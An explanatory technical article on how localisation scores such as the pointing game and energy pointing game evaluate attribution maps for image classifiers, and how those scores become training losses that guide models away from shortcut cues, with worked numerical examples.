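# Training image classifiers on explanation localisation scores

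## Attribution maps and the scores that measure where they point

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns one or more labels, such as "bicycle" or "dog", to an image. It can label an image correctly using cues that have little to do with the object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses a person as evidence for a bicycle, because the two often appear together in its training photographs. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and a model that depends on this one may fail to recognise a bicycle without a rider.

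To find shortcuts, researchers compute attribution maps, which are grids of numbers that record how much each image location contributed to the model's output for a class. A person can also mark the object with a box or an outline, which gives an annotation mask, a grid with ones on the object and zeros elsewhere. A localisation score compares the map with the mask and returns one number. Researchers designed these scores to grade methods for making maps, and later began to train classifiers on them as well. Rao and colleagues turned one of the scores, the energy pointing game, into a training loss, hoping that the model would come to rely on the object itself.

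A classifier computes a score for each class, called the logit, which rises with the evidence for that class, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods mostly explain the logit of a single class rather than its probability. After the softmax (the usual conversion when an image has exactly one label), the probability of "dog" also depends on the logits of every other class. In the formulas below, $f_k(X)$ is the logit of class $k$ for the image $X$, $x_i$ is a single input value (the red, green or blue intensity at one location), and $A_k$ is the attribution map for class $k$. Methods that work on input values give three numbers per location, one per colour, which the user has to merge, most simply by adding them.

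### How four methods compute a map

Input times Gradient multiplies each input value by the rate at which the logit changes with that value:

$$A_{k,i} = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_k(X)}{\partial x_i}$$

Many classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network behaves as a linear function near any given image, and the products above are the contributions of the input values to that function.

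The gradient is a local quantity, though, and it can vanish at a point where the input plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ its output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb is over at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the input gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $X'$ (often all black) to the real one:

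$$A_{k,i} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions likewise sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Computing the attributions takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per image.

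Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop short of the pixels. Their method works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of feature maps $U_c$, small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted feature maps, and sets negative results to zero:

$$A_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c^k \, U_c\Big), \qquad \alpha_c^k = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial U_{c,ij}}$$

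Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they expected those locations to belong to other classes, and localisation got worse when they kept the negative values. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the older networks VGG and AlexNet, and must be enlarged to overlay the image.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network instead of the explanation method. An ordinary unit outputs the dot product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit scales the weight vector to length one and raises the cosine of the angle between weights and input to a power $B$. With a large $B$, the output comes close to its maximum only if the two point in nearly the same direction, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of the class. Each layer remains a matrix multiplication,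 with a matrix that depends on the input, and all the layers together collapse into a single matrix: $f(X) = W(X)\,X$. The contribution map for class $k$ is

$$A_k = [W(X)]_k^{T} \odot X$$

where $[W(X)]_k$ is the row of the matrix for that class and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. It lists the terms whose sum is the logit, apart from a fixed bias.

The four methods differ in how much of the network they explain. Grad-CAM in its usual form covers only the computation after the last convolutional layer. This is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels, and deep layers already tend to respond to whole objects. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, applied a range of methods at the same layers, and some of the apparent differences between them essentially vanished.

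### From a map to a number

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. They took a trained classifier, named a category that was present in the image, computed the map for that category and found its highest value. A peak on an annotated object of the category is a hit, and a peak anywhere else is a miss. The accuracy for a category is

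$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\mathrm{Hits}}{\#\mathrm{Hits} + \#\mathrm{Misses}}$$

and the final score is the mean over categories. Zhang and colleagues widened each object by a margin of 15 pixels, because some of the maps were only seven cells across. They also tried a "method" that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, against 85.1% for the best real method. On the more crowded scenes of MS COCO it scored 27.7% against 53.8%. A good part of a high score can therefore come from the habit of photographers of putting the subject in the middle.

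Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced the single peak with the whole map. Their energy-based pointing game, EPG for short, is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the annotation mask:

$$\mathrm{EPG}_k = \frac{\sum_p M_{k,p} \, A^+_{k,p}}{\sum_p A^+_{k,p}}$$

The sums run over all locations $p$, $M_k$ is the mask, and $A_k^+$ is the map with its negative values set to zero. The score lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs and left out those in which the object filled more than half the frame, because almost any map scores high when the box is large. Their method scored 63.7% and Grad-CAM scored 48.1%.

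*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) defines relevance mass accuracy as the relevance inside the mask divided by the relevance in the whole image. This is nearly the same quantity as EPG, but the two can differ in how each pixel's three colour values are first combined into one non-negative number. Arras and colleagues tried ten rules for this step. The two scores are equal if the rule adds the colour values and sets negative sums to zero. A rule that takes absolute values also counts evidence against the class. They also proposed relevance rank accuracy, which takes as many of the highest-valued pixels as the mask contains and gives the fraction that lie inside it.

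(The vocabulary can mislead in the other direction too. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use an extended pointing game in which every location above a threshold is a hit or a miss. Their "energy" is the percentage of positive locations above the threshold. It is a count of locations, so the score is not the EPG.)

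Intersection over union, or IoU, requires a threshold. Call $T$ the set of locations whose attribution exceeds it, and $M$ the set of locations in the mask. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|T \cup M|}$$

which is 1 if the two sets match exactly. Practice varies on the threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes from Grad-CAM maps, while Rao and colleagues, in their study of guided training, selected the value on held-out images.

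These scores can disagree even on a map of six pixels. In one such map, the three pixels inside the box have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the three outside have the values 4, −2 and −1.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | the highest value, 4, is outside the box | miss |
| EPG | (3 + 2 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) | 6/10 |
| IoU at threshold 1.5 | 3, 2 and 4 pass; two of them are in the box; map and box together cover four pixels | 2/4 |
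| Relevance rank accuracy | the three highest values are 4, 3 and 2; two are in the box | 2/3 |

The pointing game depends only on the pixel with the highest value, so changing the 4 to 2.9 would turn the miss into a hit. The EPG depends on amounts, so the stray pixel lowers the score by 40 percentage points, its share of the positive attribution. The IoU counts the 4 and the 2 equally because both pass the threshold, and it treats the pixel with value 1 as part of the object that the map missed. The IoU would be 3/4 with a threshold of 0.5 and zero with a threshold of 3.5. The two negative values represent evidence against the class, but they affect none of the four results.

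Published comparisons show the same kind of disagreement. *G-CAME* (2023) evaluates explanation methods for object detectors, models that draw a box around each object they find. For one method, D-RISE, the peak of the map fell inside the correct box in 86% of cases, but only 18.4% of the map's energy did, which suggests that the maps often peak in the right place but are otherwise diffuse. Zhang and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared two versions of their own method. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant" to leave only the distinctive evidence. On the network GoogleNet, it raised pointing accuracy on PASCAL VOC from 79.3% to 85.1%. However, when the task was to box the dominant object in an ImageNet photograph with an IoU of at least 0.5, the contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the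 plain one. It usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object, so it could point to the object without covering enough of it to produce an accurate box. Arras and colleagues consider this a flaw in IoU, since a classifier may well base its decision on part of an object.

### What the scores take for granted

Researchers used all of these scores to compare attribution methods on a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues kept the same trained classifier and changed only the method, so any difference in score had to come from the method. These differences are not always stable. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) computed the energy-based score for six methods on VGG-16, a network also used in the *Score-CAM* experiments, and all six scored between 39.70% and 40.27%. Score-CAM led Grad-CAM by 0.15 points, down from more than 15 in the original test. Some of the change may be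 due to image selection, since the original test excluded large objects and the later one used 2,000 randomly chosen images.

Treating a higher score as a sign of a better explanation assumes that the model uses the object. If a classifier recognises cows by the pasture, an accurate map marks the grass and gets a low score, while an inaccurate map that happens to outline the cow gets a high one. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that good classifiers miss a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues show, the map highlights a faucet because faucets and sinks tend to appear together. They describe this focus as false, but the map was right if the network had learned to use the faucet.

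Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2017, against measuring the percentage of attribution inside a box. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf under the insect, and the leaf may have contributed to the prediction. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image, so they judged methods by axioms such as completeness.

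Arras and colleagues tried to build test images for which the assumption holds. They rendered scenes with three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface and paired them with questions, for example about the material of the tiny cyan sphere. Nearly 40,000 of the questions depend on a single object, and the background is the same everywhere, so it carries no information. A model that answers such questions well has to get its evidence from the objects, although the drawback is that the images are synthetic.

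The grid pointing game, described in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), arranges $n \times n$ real images of different classes in a grid, computes the map for one of the classes, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. This is the EPG with a grid cell in place of the box. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniformly random one scores $1/n^2$, which is 1/9 for the paper's three-by-three grids. The test uses the images that the model classifies most confidently, because no map can be expected to single out an image that the model fails to recognise when it is shown alone. The advantage over boxes is that a cell includes the background, so a model that classifies cows by their pasture isn't penalised when its map highlights the pasture around the cow.

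Evidence can still cross from one cell to another. In their comparison of attribution methods, Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The model classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog also raise the logit for the other, so a map that marks both is accurate but scores lower. Their stricter test, DiFull, passes each image through the network separately and gives each its own classification stage. Cells then cannot influence each other, so any attribution in the wrong cell is certainly an error. They concede that typical networks are not built this way, and they offer an intermediate version, DiPart, in which neighbouring images can still have some influence.

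### Plausibility and faithfulness

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a person would mark as relevant, and faithful if it agrees with what the model's output depends on. Localisation scores measure plausibility, since the annotator draws the mask without reference to the model. They are a fair guide to faithfulness only for a model that works the way a person expects. For example, an edge detector can do well in the pointing game even though it only traces outlines and would produce the same picture for any classifier.

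Faithfulness tests alter the image and record how the output changes. *RISE* (2018) proposes two, neither of which needs an annotation mask. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and plots the probability of the class. A steep drop gives a small area under the curve, which counts in favour of the map. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty image, and a large area counts in the map's favour.

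The deletion and insertion tests also have weaknesses. A photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason alone. Wang and Wang masked pixels of ImageNet photographs and found that the performance of VGG-16 fell faster when the order was random than when it followed a Grad-CAM map. By this measure, random numbers would be the better explanation. The two tests also favour different kinds of map. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better under deletion and spread-out maps do better under insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to a real image, while insertion starts far from one.

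Wang and Wang also raise a more basic objection. People want explanations largely to discover where a model departs from their expectations, but a localisation score counts a map that shows such a departure as an error. They demonstrate this with a linear classifier for handwritten digits, because in a linear model each pixel's contribution is exactly its weight times its value. At first, the largest contribution fell inside the box around the digit in 100% of the images. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it became the largest contributor for every class. This raised all the class scores by the same amount, so no prediction changed and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing game score dropped to 0%, although the maps were exact before and after the change.

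One could reply that the corner pixel contributes to every class score but does not affect the choice between classes, so a map of the difference between two scores would have left it out. That is a fair point about which output a map should explain, but it does not help with a model that does decide by the background. Wang and Wang's second demonstration is closer to that case. They changed photographs, too slightly for people to see, so that an untrained VGG-16 network classified 99.956% of them correctly. The Grad-CAM maps for this network look worse than those for a trained one, but it would be odd to blame Grad-CAM, because the network had never learned anything about objects. Wang and Wang attribute the gap between map and expectation to the model, and they regard it as the place to start debugging.

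## How a localisation score becomes a training loss

If an attribution map shows that a classifier recognises cows by the pasture around them, its developers can collect photographs of cows on beaches. They can also keep the same data and change the training loss, the number that training reduces. A computer calculates the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change with each of the network's weights, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss usually measures only labelling errors, but researchers can add a term that measures how much attribution falls in the wrong place.

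### Penalties on explanations

Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun took a step in this direction in 1992. They penalised large input gradients wherever in the input they occurred, and found that this can improve a network's performance on new data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the penalty selective. In their method an expert marks the input values that should not matter, and training shrinks the gradients there:

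$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{right reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} R_{nd} \, g_{nd}^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class, and $R_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert considers input value $d$ of example $n$ irrelevant. The $\lambda_2$ term is a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small.

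Ross and colleagues decided against a penalty that would require large gradients on the relevant inputs, because many good models have small gradients when an example lies far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. Their stated premise is that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining the explanations should also constrain the behaviour. Input gradients are faithful in a narrow sense. They measure exactly how the model responds to very small changes in the input, but they can be close to zero for an input that mattered a great deal.

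Ross and colleagues' simplest experiment used images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels, in which either of two rules gave the right label: the four corners share one colour, or the three pixels in the top middle all differ. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising the corners made it switch to the other rule, though over a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both. The switch required annotations for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. They inferred the switch from where the gradients were largest, but the penalty acts on those gradients directly. Accuracy is a more independent check, and it was no better than guessing when the penalty covered both rules. Ross and colleagues caution that this accuracy figure may mislead because they had to make the penalty so strong in this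 case.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, applied the idea to Grad-CAM maps, partly for a different purpose. They wanted maps that cover the whole object, as a starting point for segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image with its category), whereas an ordinary classifier's map tends to cover only the most distinctive part. Their system, GAIN, removes the highlighted region from the image and runs the rest through the network again. Training then lowers the class score of what remains, so the map has to spread until nothing recognisable is left outside it. An extended version also uses masks $H_k$ drawn by people, and penalises the squared difference between map and mask:

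$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k (A_k - H_k)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of classes in the image. This term enters the total with a weight of 10, next to a weight of 1 for the erasing term. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 test set, maps from GAIN raised the mean IoU of an existing segmentation method from 51.7% to 56.8%, and the extended version reached 59.6% with only 200 masks. For segmentation, a more complete map is valuable in itself, whatever the classifier relies on. But Li and colleagues also proposed the method against shortcuts. In their example, a network that has always seen boats on water has no incentive to look at the boat alone.

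Some maps of this kind are not worth supervising. In many models that answer questions about images, an attention mechanism assigns weights to regions of the image before a later stage produces the answer. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that training these weights to match human attention brought them closer to it but did not reduce the models' tendency to guess the answer from the wording of the question, because the later stage could still produce an answer without using the image. HINT therefore supervises gradient-based importance, which takes into account how the model gets from the regions to the answer, and trains its ranking of the regions to agree with the human one.

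### The joint objective

Later methods differ in the map they use and in how they compare it with the annotation, but most share one form, which Rao and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is binary cross-entropy in their experiments. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, because a photograph can contain several kinds of object. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ is the localisation loss, and the guidance weight $\lambda_{\text{loc}}$ sets its influence. Training on this sum is known as model guidance. For the Energy loss, the localisation term is simply the score with its sign reversed:

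$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc},k} = -\,\mathrm{EPG}_k$$

Rao and colleagues hope the summed loss will produce correct labels, more attribution on the object and less on the background, but it does not guarantee all three. If a change to the network improves the attribution map but makes the predicted labels less accurate, the guidance weight determines whether training makes that change.

The usual way to choose such a weight is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. Ross and colleagues advise against this when the held-out images contain the same shortcut as the training images, because a model that exploits the shortcut will then score higher. They instead raise the weight until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger weight outweighed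 the classification loss so heavily that the model did no better than guessing. Rao and colleagues try three weights for every configuration (0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 for the Energy loss) and keep all the models that offer a defensible compromise between classification and localisation. When only a small fraction of the images had boxes, they multiplied these weights by 100 so that the localisation term kept its overall influence.

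Training on the sum appears to be stable in practice. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), the classification and explanation losses fell together, and the guided model's total loss stayed close to an unguided model's classification loss. These results don't show whether the network uses different evidence, because the explanation loss would also fall if only the map changed.

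### Which scores have a usable gradient

A localisation score can serve as a loss only if a small change in the map produces a small change in the score. The pointing game does not meet this condition. In the six-pixel map from the previous section, with 3, 2 and 1 inside the box and 4, −2 and −1 outside, the peak is the stray 4, so the result is a miss. Lowering the 4 to 3.9 improves the map, but the result is still a miss. The score stays constant until the stray pixel drops below 3, and then it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

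IoU has the same problem because of its threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, the stray pixel counts in full whether its value is 4 or 1.6, so training has no reason to reduce it. One remedy is to soften the threshold. Li and colleagues needed a trainable way to cut the highlighted region out of the image, and they replaced the hard cut-off at $\sigma$ with a steep S-shaped curve,

$$T(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\omega (A - \sigma))}$$

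which is close to 0 well below the threshold and close to 1 well above it. A softened IoU is possible along the same lines. However, the user must choose the steepness $\omega$ as well as the threshold, and locations far from the threshold still receive almost no gradient.

The EPG needs neither a peak nor a threshold. Call the positive attribution inside the mask $N = \sum_p M_p A^+_p$ and the total positive attribution $S = \sum_p A^+_p$, so that $\mathrm{EPG} = N/S$. If a location $q$ has positive attribution, raising it by a small amount raises $S$ by the same amount, and raises $N$ only if $q$ lies inside the mask. The quotient rule then gives

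$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{EPG}}{\partial A_q} = \frac{M_q S - N}{S^2} = \frac{M_q - \mathrm{EPG}}{S}$$

In the example, $N = 6$, $S = 10$ and the EPG is 0.6. Each of the three pixels inside the box has a gradient of $(1 - 0.6)/10 = +0.04$, and the stray pixel has $(0 - 0.6)/10 = -0.06$. Training on the Energy loss therefore raises the 3, the 2 and the 1 equally and lowers the 4. The two negative pixels have a gradient of zero, because the score replaces negative values with zero, so changing them slightly doesn't affect it.

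The score also stays the same if every attribution doubles, since $N$ and $S$ double together. A model cannot improve its EPG just by making the whole map stronger or weaker. In fact, the EPG depends only on the ratio $r$ of the positive attribution inside the mask to that outside it:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

The ratio in the example is 6/4, or 1.5, which again gives an EPG of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Doubling everything inside the box or halving everything outside it would raise the ratio to 3 and the EPG to 0.75.

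Rao and colleagues describe their loss in two ways. In one place they write that it optimises for more attribution inside the mask and less outside, and in another that it only directs the model on which features *not* to use. The first description is right for a single training step, because the gradient of the EPG score is positive inside the mask and negative outside. The balance shifts during training, however. With a total attribution of 10 and an EPG of 0.1, the gradient is +0.09 inside and −0.01 outside. At an EPG of 0.95, it is +0.005 inside and −0.095 outside, so the loss acts almost entirely on the background, which is closer to the second description.

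At its minimum, the Energy loss only rules out features outside the box. Once no positive attribution remains there, the gradient is zero everywhere, even if a single pixel in a corner of the box carries all the evidence. Before that point, the loss does not favour any part of the box either, since all pixels inside it with positive attribution have the same gradient, and those with zero or negative attribution have none. Boxes drawn too large therefore do limited harm, because the loss merely stops penalising the extra strip of background. However, the loss also does not discourage a model from using other objects inside the box as evidence, such as a rider's legs, which usually fall within the box around the bicycle.

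### Other localisation losses

Rao and colleagues compare the Energy loss with three losses from earlier work. Two of them use the positive part of the map divided by its highest value, $\hat{A}^+ = A^+ / \max(A^+)$. The $L_1$ loss is the average distance between this normalised map and the mask, over an image of $H \times W$ locations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L_1} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_p \big| M_p - \hat{A}^+_p \big|$$

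In the example, the normalised values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 inside the box and 1, 0 and 0 outside. The distances add up to 2.5, and dividing by six gives about 0.417. The loss is zero only if the map has its maximum value at every location in the box and is zero or negative everywhere else. The loss therefore penalises a model for not using background inside the box, such as the sky between the spokes of a bicycle.

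The per-pixel cross-entropy loss averages a logarithmic penalty over the $|M|$ locations inside the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_p M_p \log \hat{A}^+_p$$

The example gives $-(\log 0.75 + \log 0.5 + \log 0.25)/3$, or about 0.789. A complete binary cross-entropy would also include a term for the locations outside the mask, which this version omits. If one of the negative pixels outside the box rose to 3.9, the EPG would fall from 0.6 to 0.43, but the cross-entropy loss would stay at 0.789. The background affects this loss only if it contains the map's highest value, because that value sets the normalisation.

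The logarithm also creates a practical problem, because it goes to minus infinity when a location in the box has no positive attribution. In *"Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations" - A Reproducibility Study*, Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) ran the original code with this loss and got "not a number" instead of a loss value, so they had to leave the loss out of their comparison. They do not name a cause, but a logarithm of zero is plausible.

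RRR\*, named after *Right for the Right Reasons*, acts only outside the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum_p (1 - M_p) \, \hat{A}_p^2$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the whole map, including negative values, divided by its largest absolute value. The three outside pixels become 1, −0.5 and −0.25, and their squares sum to 1.3125. Of the four losses, only this one penalises background evidence *against* the class. It sums over all locations instead of averaging, so it can become very large, and Rao and colleagues give it one hundredth of the Energy loss's guidance weight.

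Ross and colleagues' version does not divide by the maximum. With the division, the stray pixel's normalised value is 1 as long as it remains the largest in the map. Lowering it from 4 to 3.5 therefore leaves its own penalty unchanged but increases the normalised size of the two negative pixels, so the loss rises to about 1.41. Software that treats the maximum as a constant during differentiation avoids this.

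The following maps show the differences. Each has three pixels inside the box and three outside. A lower loss is better in every column.

| Inside the box | Outside the box | $L_1$ | Cross-entropy | RRR\* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 4, −2, −1 | 0.417 | 0.789 | 1.3125 | −0.6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | infinite | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
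| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |

All four losses are at their minimum when the map fills the box exactly. RRR\* and the Energy loss are also at their minimum when the map has one bright pixel in the box, but the losses that require a filled box are not. The cross-entropy loss is also at its minimum for a completely uniform map, which contains no information about the object. The benchmark results show that how the losses perform on real photographs depends on the score used to judge them.

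Researchers have also modified the Energy loss. To offset the advantage that large boxes have in the EPG, Sauter and colleagues proposed

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy*}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EPG}}{(\text{box area})^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the area measured in pixels. For any one image the area is fixed, so the correction does not change which map is best. It multiplies the gradient by a constant, 1/10 for a box of 10 by 10 pixels and 1/100 for one of 100 by 100. In effect it gives images with large objects a smaller guidance weight, and it weakens guidance overall unless the user raises $\lambda_{\text{loc}}$ to compensate. That may partly explain why the modified loss produced better classification but a lower EPG than the original in their test.

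Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, use a loss closely related to the Energy loss for chest X-rays. They rescale each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and discard every value below 0.5. The loss is the share of the remaining attribution that falls outside the boxes. For the six-pixel map, with negative values set to zero as in Grad-CAM, 0.75 and 0.5 remain inside and 1 remains outside, which gives a loss of 1/2.25, or about 0.44. The cut-off concentrates the penalty on the strongest attribution, but attribution below half the peak goes unpenalised even if it covers a large part of the background.

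### The training step and its cost

An ordinary training step runs the image forward through the network to get the logits, then runs backward from the loss to get the gradient for each weight. Guidance adds a stage between these two passes. The software picks a class present in the image, runs backward from that class's logit to the input (or to whichever layer the map describes), and builds the attribution map from the result. It then compares the map with the mask to get the localisation loss, adds this to the classification loss, and runs backward from the total.

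That final pass has to differentiate something that already contains a derivative. With Input times Gradient, where $A_{k,i} = x_i \, \partial f_k / \partial x_i$, the gradient of the localisation loss for a network weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}}{\partial A_{k,i}} \; x_i \, \frac{\partial^2 f_k(X)}{\partial \theta \, \partial x_i}$$

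For the Energy loss, the factor $\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} / \partial A_{k,i}$ is the EPG gradient above with its sign reversed. The last factor describes how the logit's sensitivity to an input changes with the weight.

Suppose a linear model's logit is the weighted sum of six inputs, with weights 3, 2, 1, 4, −2 and −1. If every input equals 1, the attributions equal the weights. A step of size 10 against the gradient of the Energy loss adds 0.4 to the weights 3, 2 and 1, which are inside the box, and subtracts 0.6 from the weight 4, which is outside it. The weights become 3.4, 2.4, 1.4, 3.4, −2 and −1, and the EPG rises from 0.6 to 7.2/10.6, or about 0.68. In this model, the map can change only if the weights that produce the prediction change too. A deep network can produce a given map in many more ways, including some that leave the evidence it uses largely unchanged.

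ReLU networks are linear around any given image, so their second derivative with respect to the input is zero, but training on the map uses the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the weights, which need not be zero. For example, a single active unit with output $v \cdot w x$ has an input gradient of $v w$, which depends on both weights, so training can adjust it. The map also depends on which units are active, but units switch on or off abruptly, so the switch gives the localisation loss no gradient, for the same reason as with the threshold in IoU.

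The software must support this kind of double differentiation. The original B-cos code computed the map from the matrix $W(X)$ but did not allow differentiation through that matrix, so Rao and colleagues had to write a new version. Because Integrated Gradients is slow to compute, they used it only with $\mathcal{X}$-DNNs, for which a single backward pass computes it exactly.

Some researchers avoid the second derivative by holding part of the map constant. In Grad-CAM, only the weights on the feature maps (the channel weights) contain a gradient. Faruqui and Dubey treat these weights as constants in three transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), but differentiate through them in their convolutional network, EfficientNet-B1. The extra differentiation is easy there because they use the last feature maps. The network averages each of these maps and passes the averages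 to a linear classifier, so the channel weights are the classifier's weights divided by the number of cells in a map.

The shortcut for the transformers holds the channel weights constant, so the localisation loss can change where features respond but sends no gradient to the layers that turn those features into a class score. Only the classification loss trains those layers. A better map from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier has learned to weigh its features differently.

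Computation also grows with the number of classes, since each one needs its own map and backward pass. For a photograph with a person, a bicycle and a dog, Rao and colleagues choose one of the three at random each time the image comes up in training, and compare its map only with the boxes for that class. Over many rounds, this approximates the average over all three with a third as many maps. They still evaluate every class at test time. Faruqui and Dubey compute a map for every annotated abnormality in an X-ray. They average the losses within each abnormality first and then across abnormalities, so that a common finding does not outweigh a rare one.

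Applying the loss at a later layer also saves time. The backward pass for the map then stops partway through the network, and the software enlarges the coarser map to the size of the image. Rao and colleagues guided a B-cos ResNet-50 at several depths and measured the EPG at the input each time. Guidance at the second of three intermediate layers brought similar gains to guidance at the input and made training 1.7 times as fast. Guidance at the third made it twice as fast. This finding has less support than others in the study because Sauter and colleagues did not check it, as this would have taken too much computation. They used about 75 hours on an A100 graphics processor to reproduce 18 of the 480 guided models and test some extensions.

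Every version of the EPG is also undefined when the map contains no positive attribution, because the score is then zero divided by zero. This happens when nothing in the image counts in favour of the class. Small positive attributions can also cause problems, since the EPG gradient has the total $S$ in its denominator and grows tenfold if the attributions shrink to a tenth. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the division by zero and gives an all-negative map a score of zero, but the image still contributes nothing to the guidance because negative locations have no gradient. Faruqui and Dubey add a constant of $10^{-8}$ when they rescale the map, but not to the ratio in their published formula.

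### A trainable stand-in for the pointing game

The pointing game itself can also become a loss, if a margin replaces the verdict of hit or miss. Yang, Kafle and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations*, developed such a loss for models that relate text to images. A person marks the region that a phrase describes, and training adjusts the model so that its gradient-based map for the phrase agrees with that region. They call the objective Attention Mask Consistency. Its main component compares the two highest values:

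$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \max\Big(0,\; \max_p \big[(1 - M_p) A_p\big] - \max_p \big[M_p A_p\big] + \Delta_2 \Big)$$

The loss is zero only if the peak inside the region exceeds the peak outside by at least the margin $\Delta_2$. With a margin of 0.5, the six-pixel map has a loss of 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5. Unlike the pointing game score, the loss responds to small changes, so lowering the outside peak from 4 to 3.9 reduces it to 1.4. With an outside peak of 2.9, the map would count as a hit in the pointing game, but the loss would still be 0.4. It reaches zero only when the outside peak falls to 2.5.

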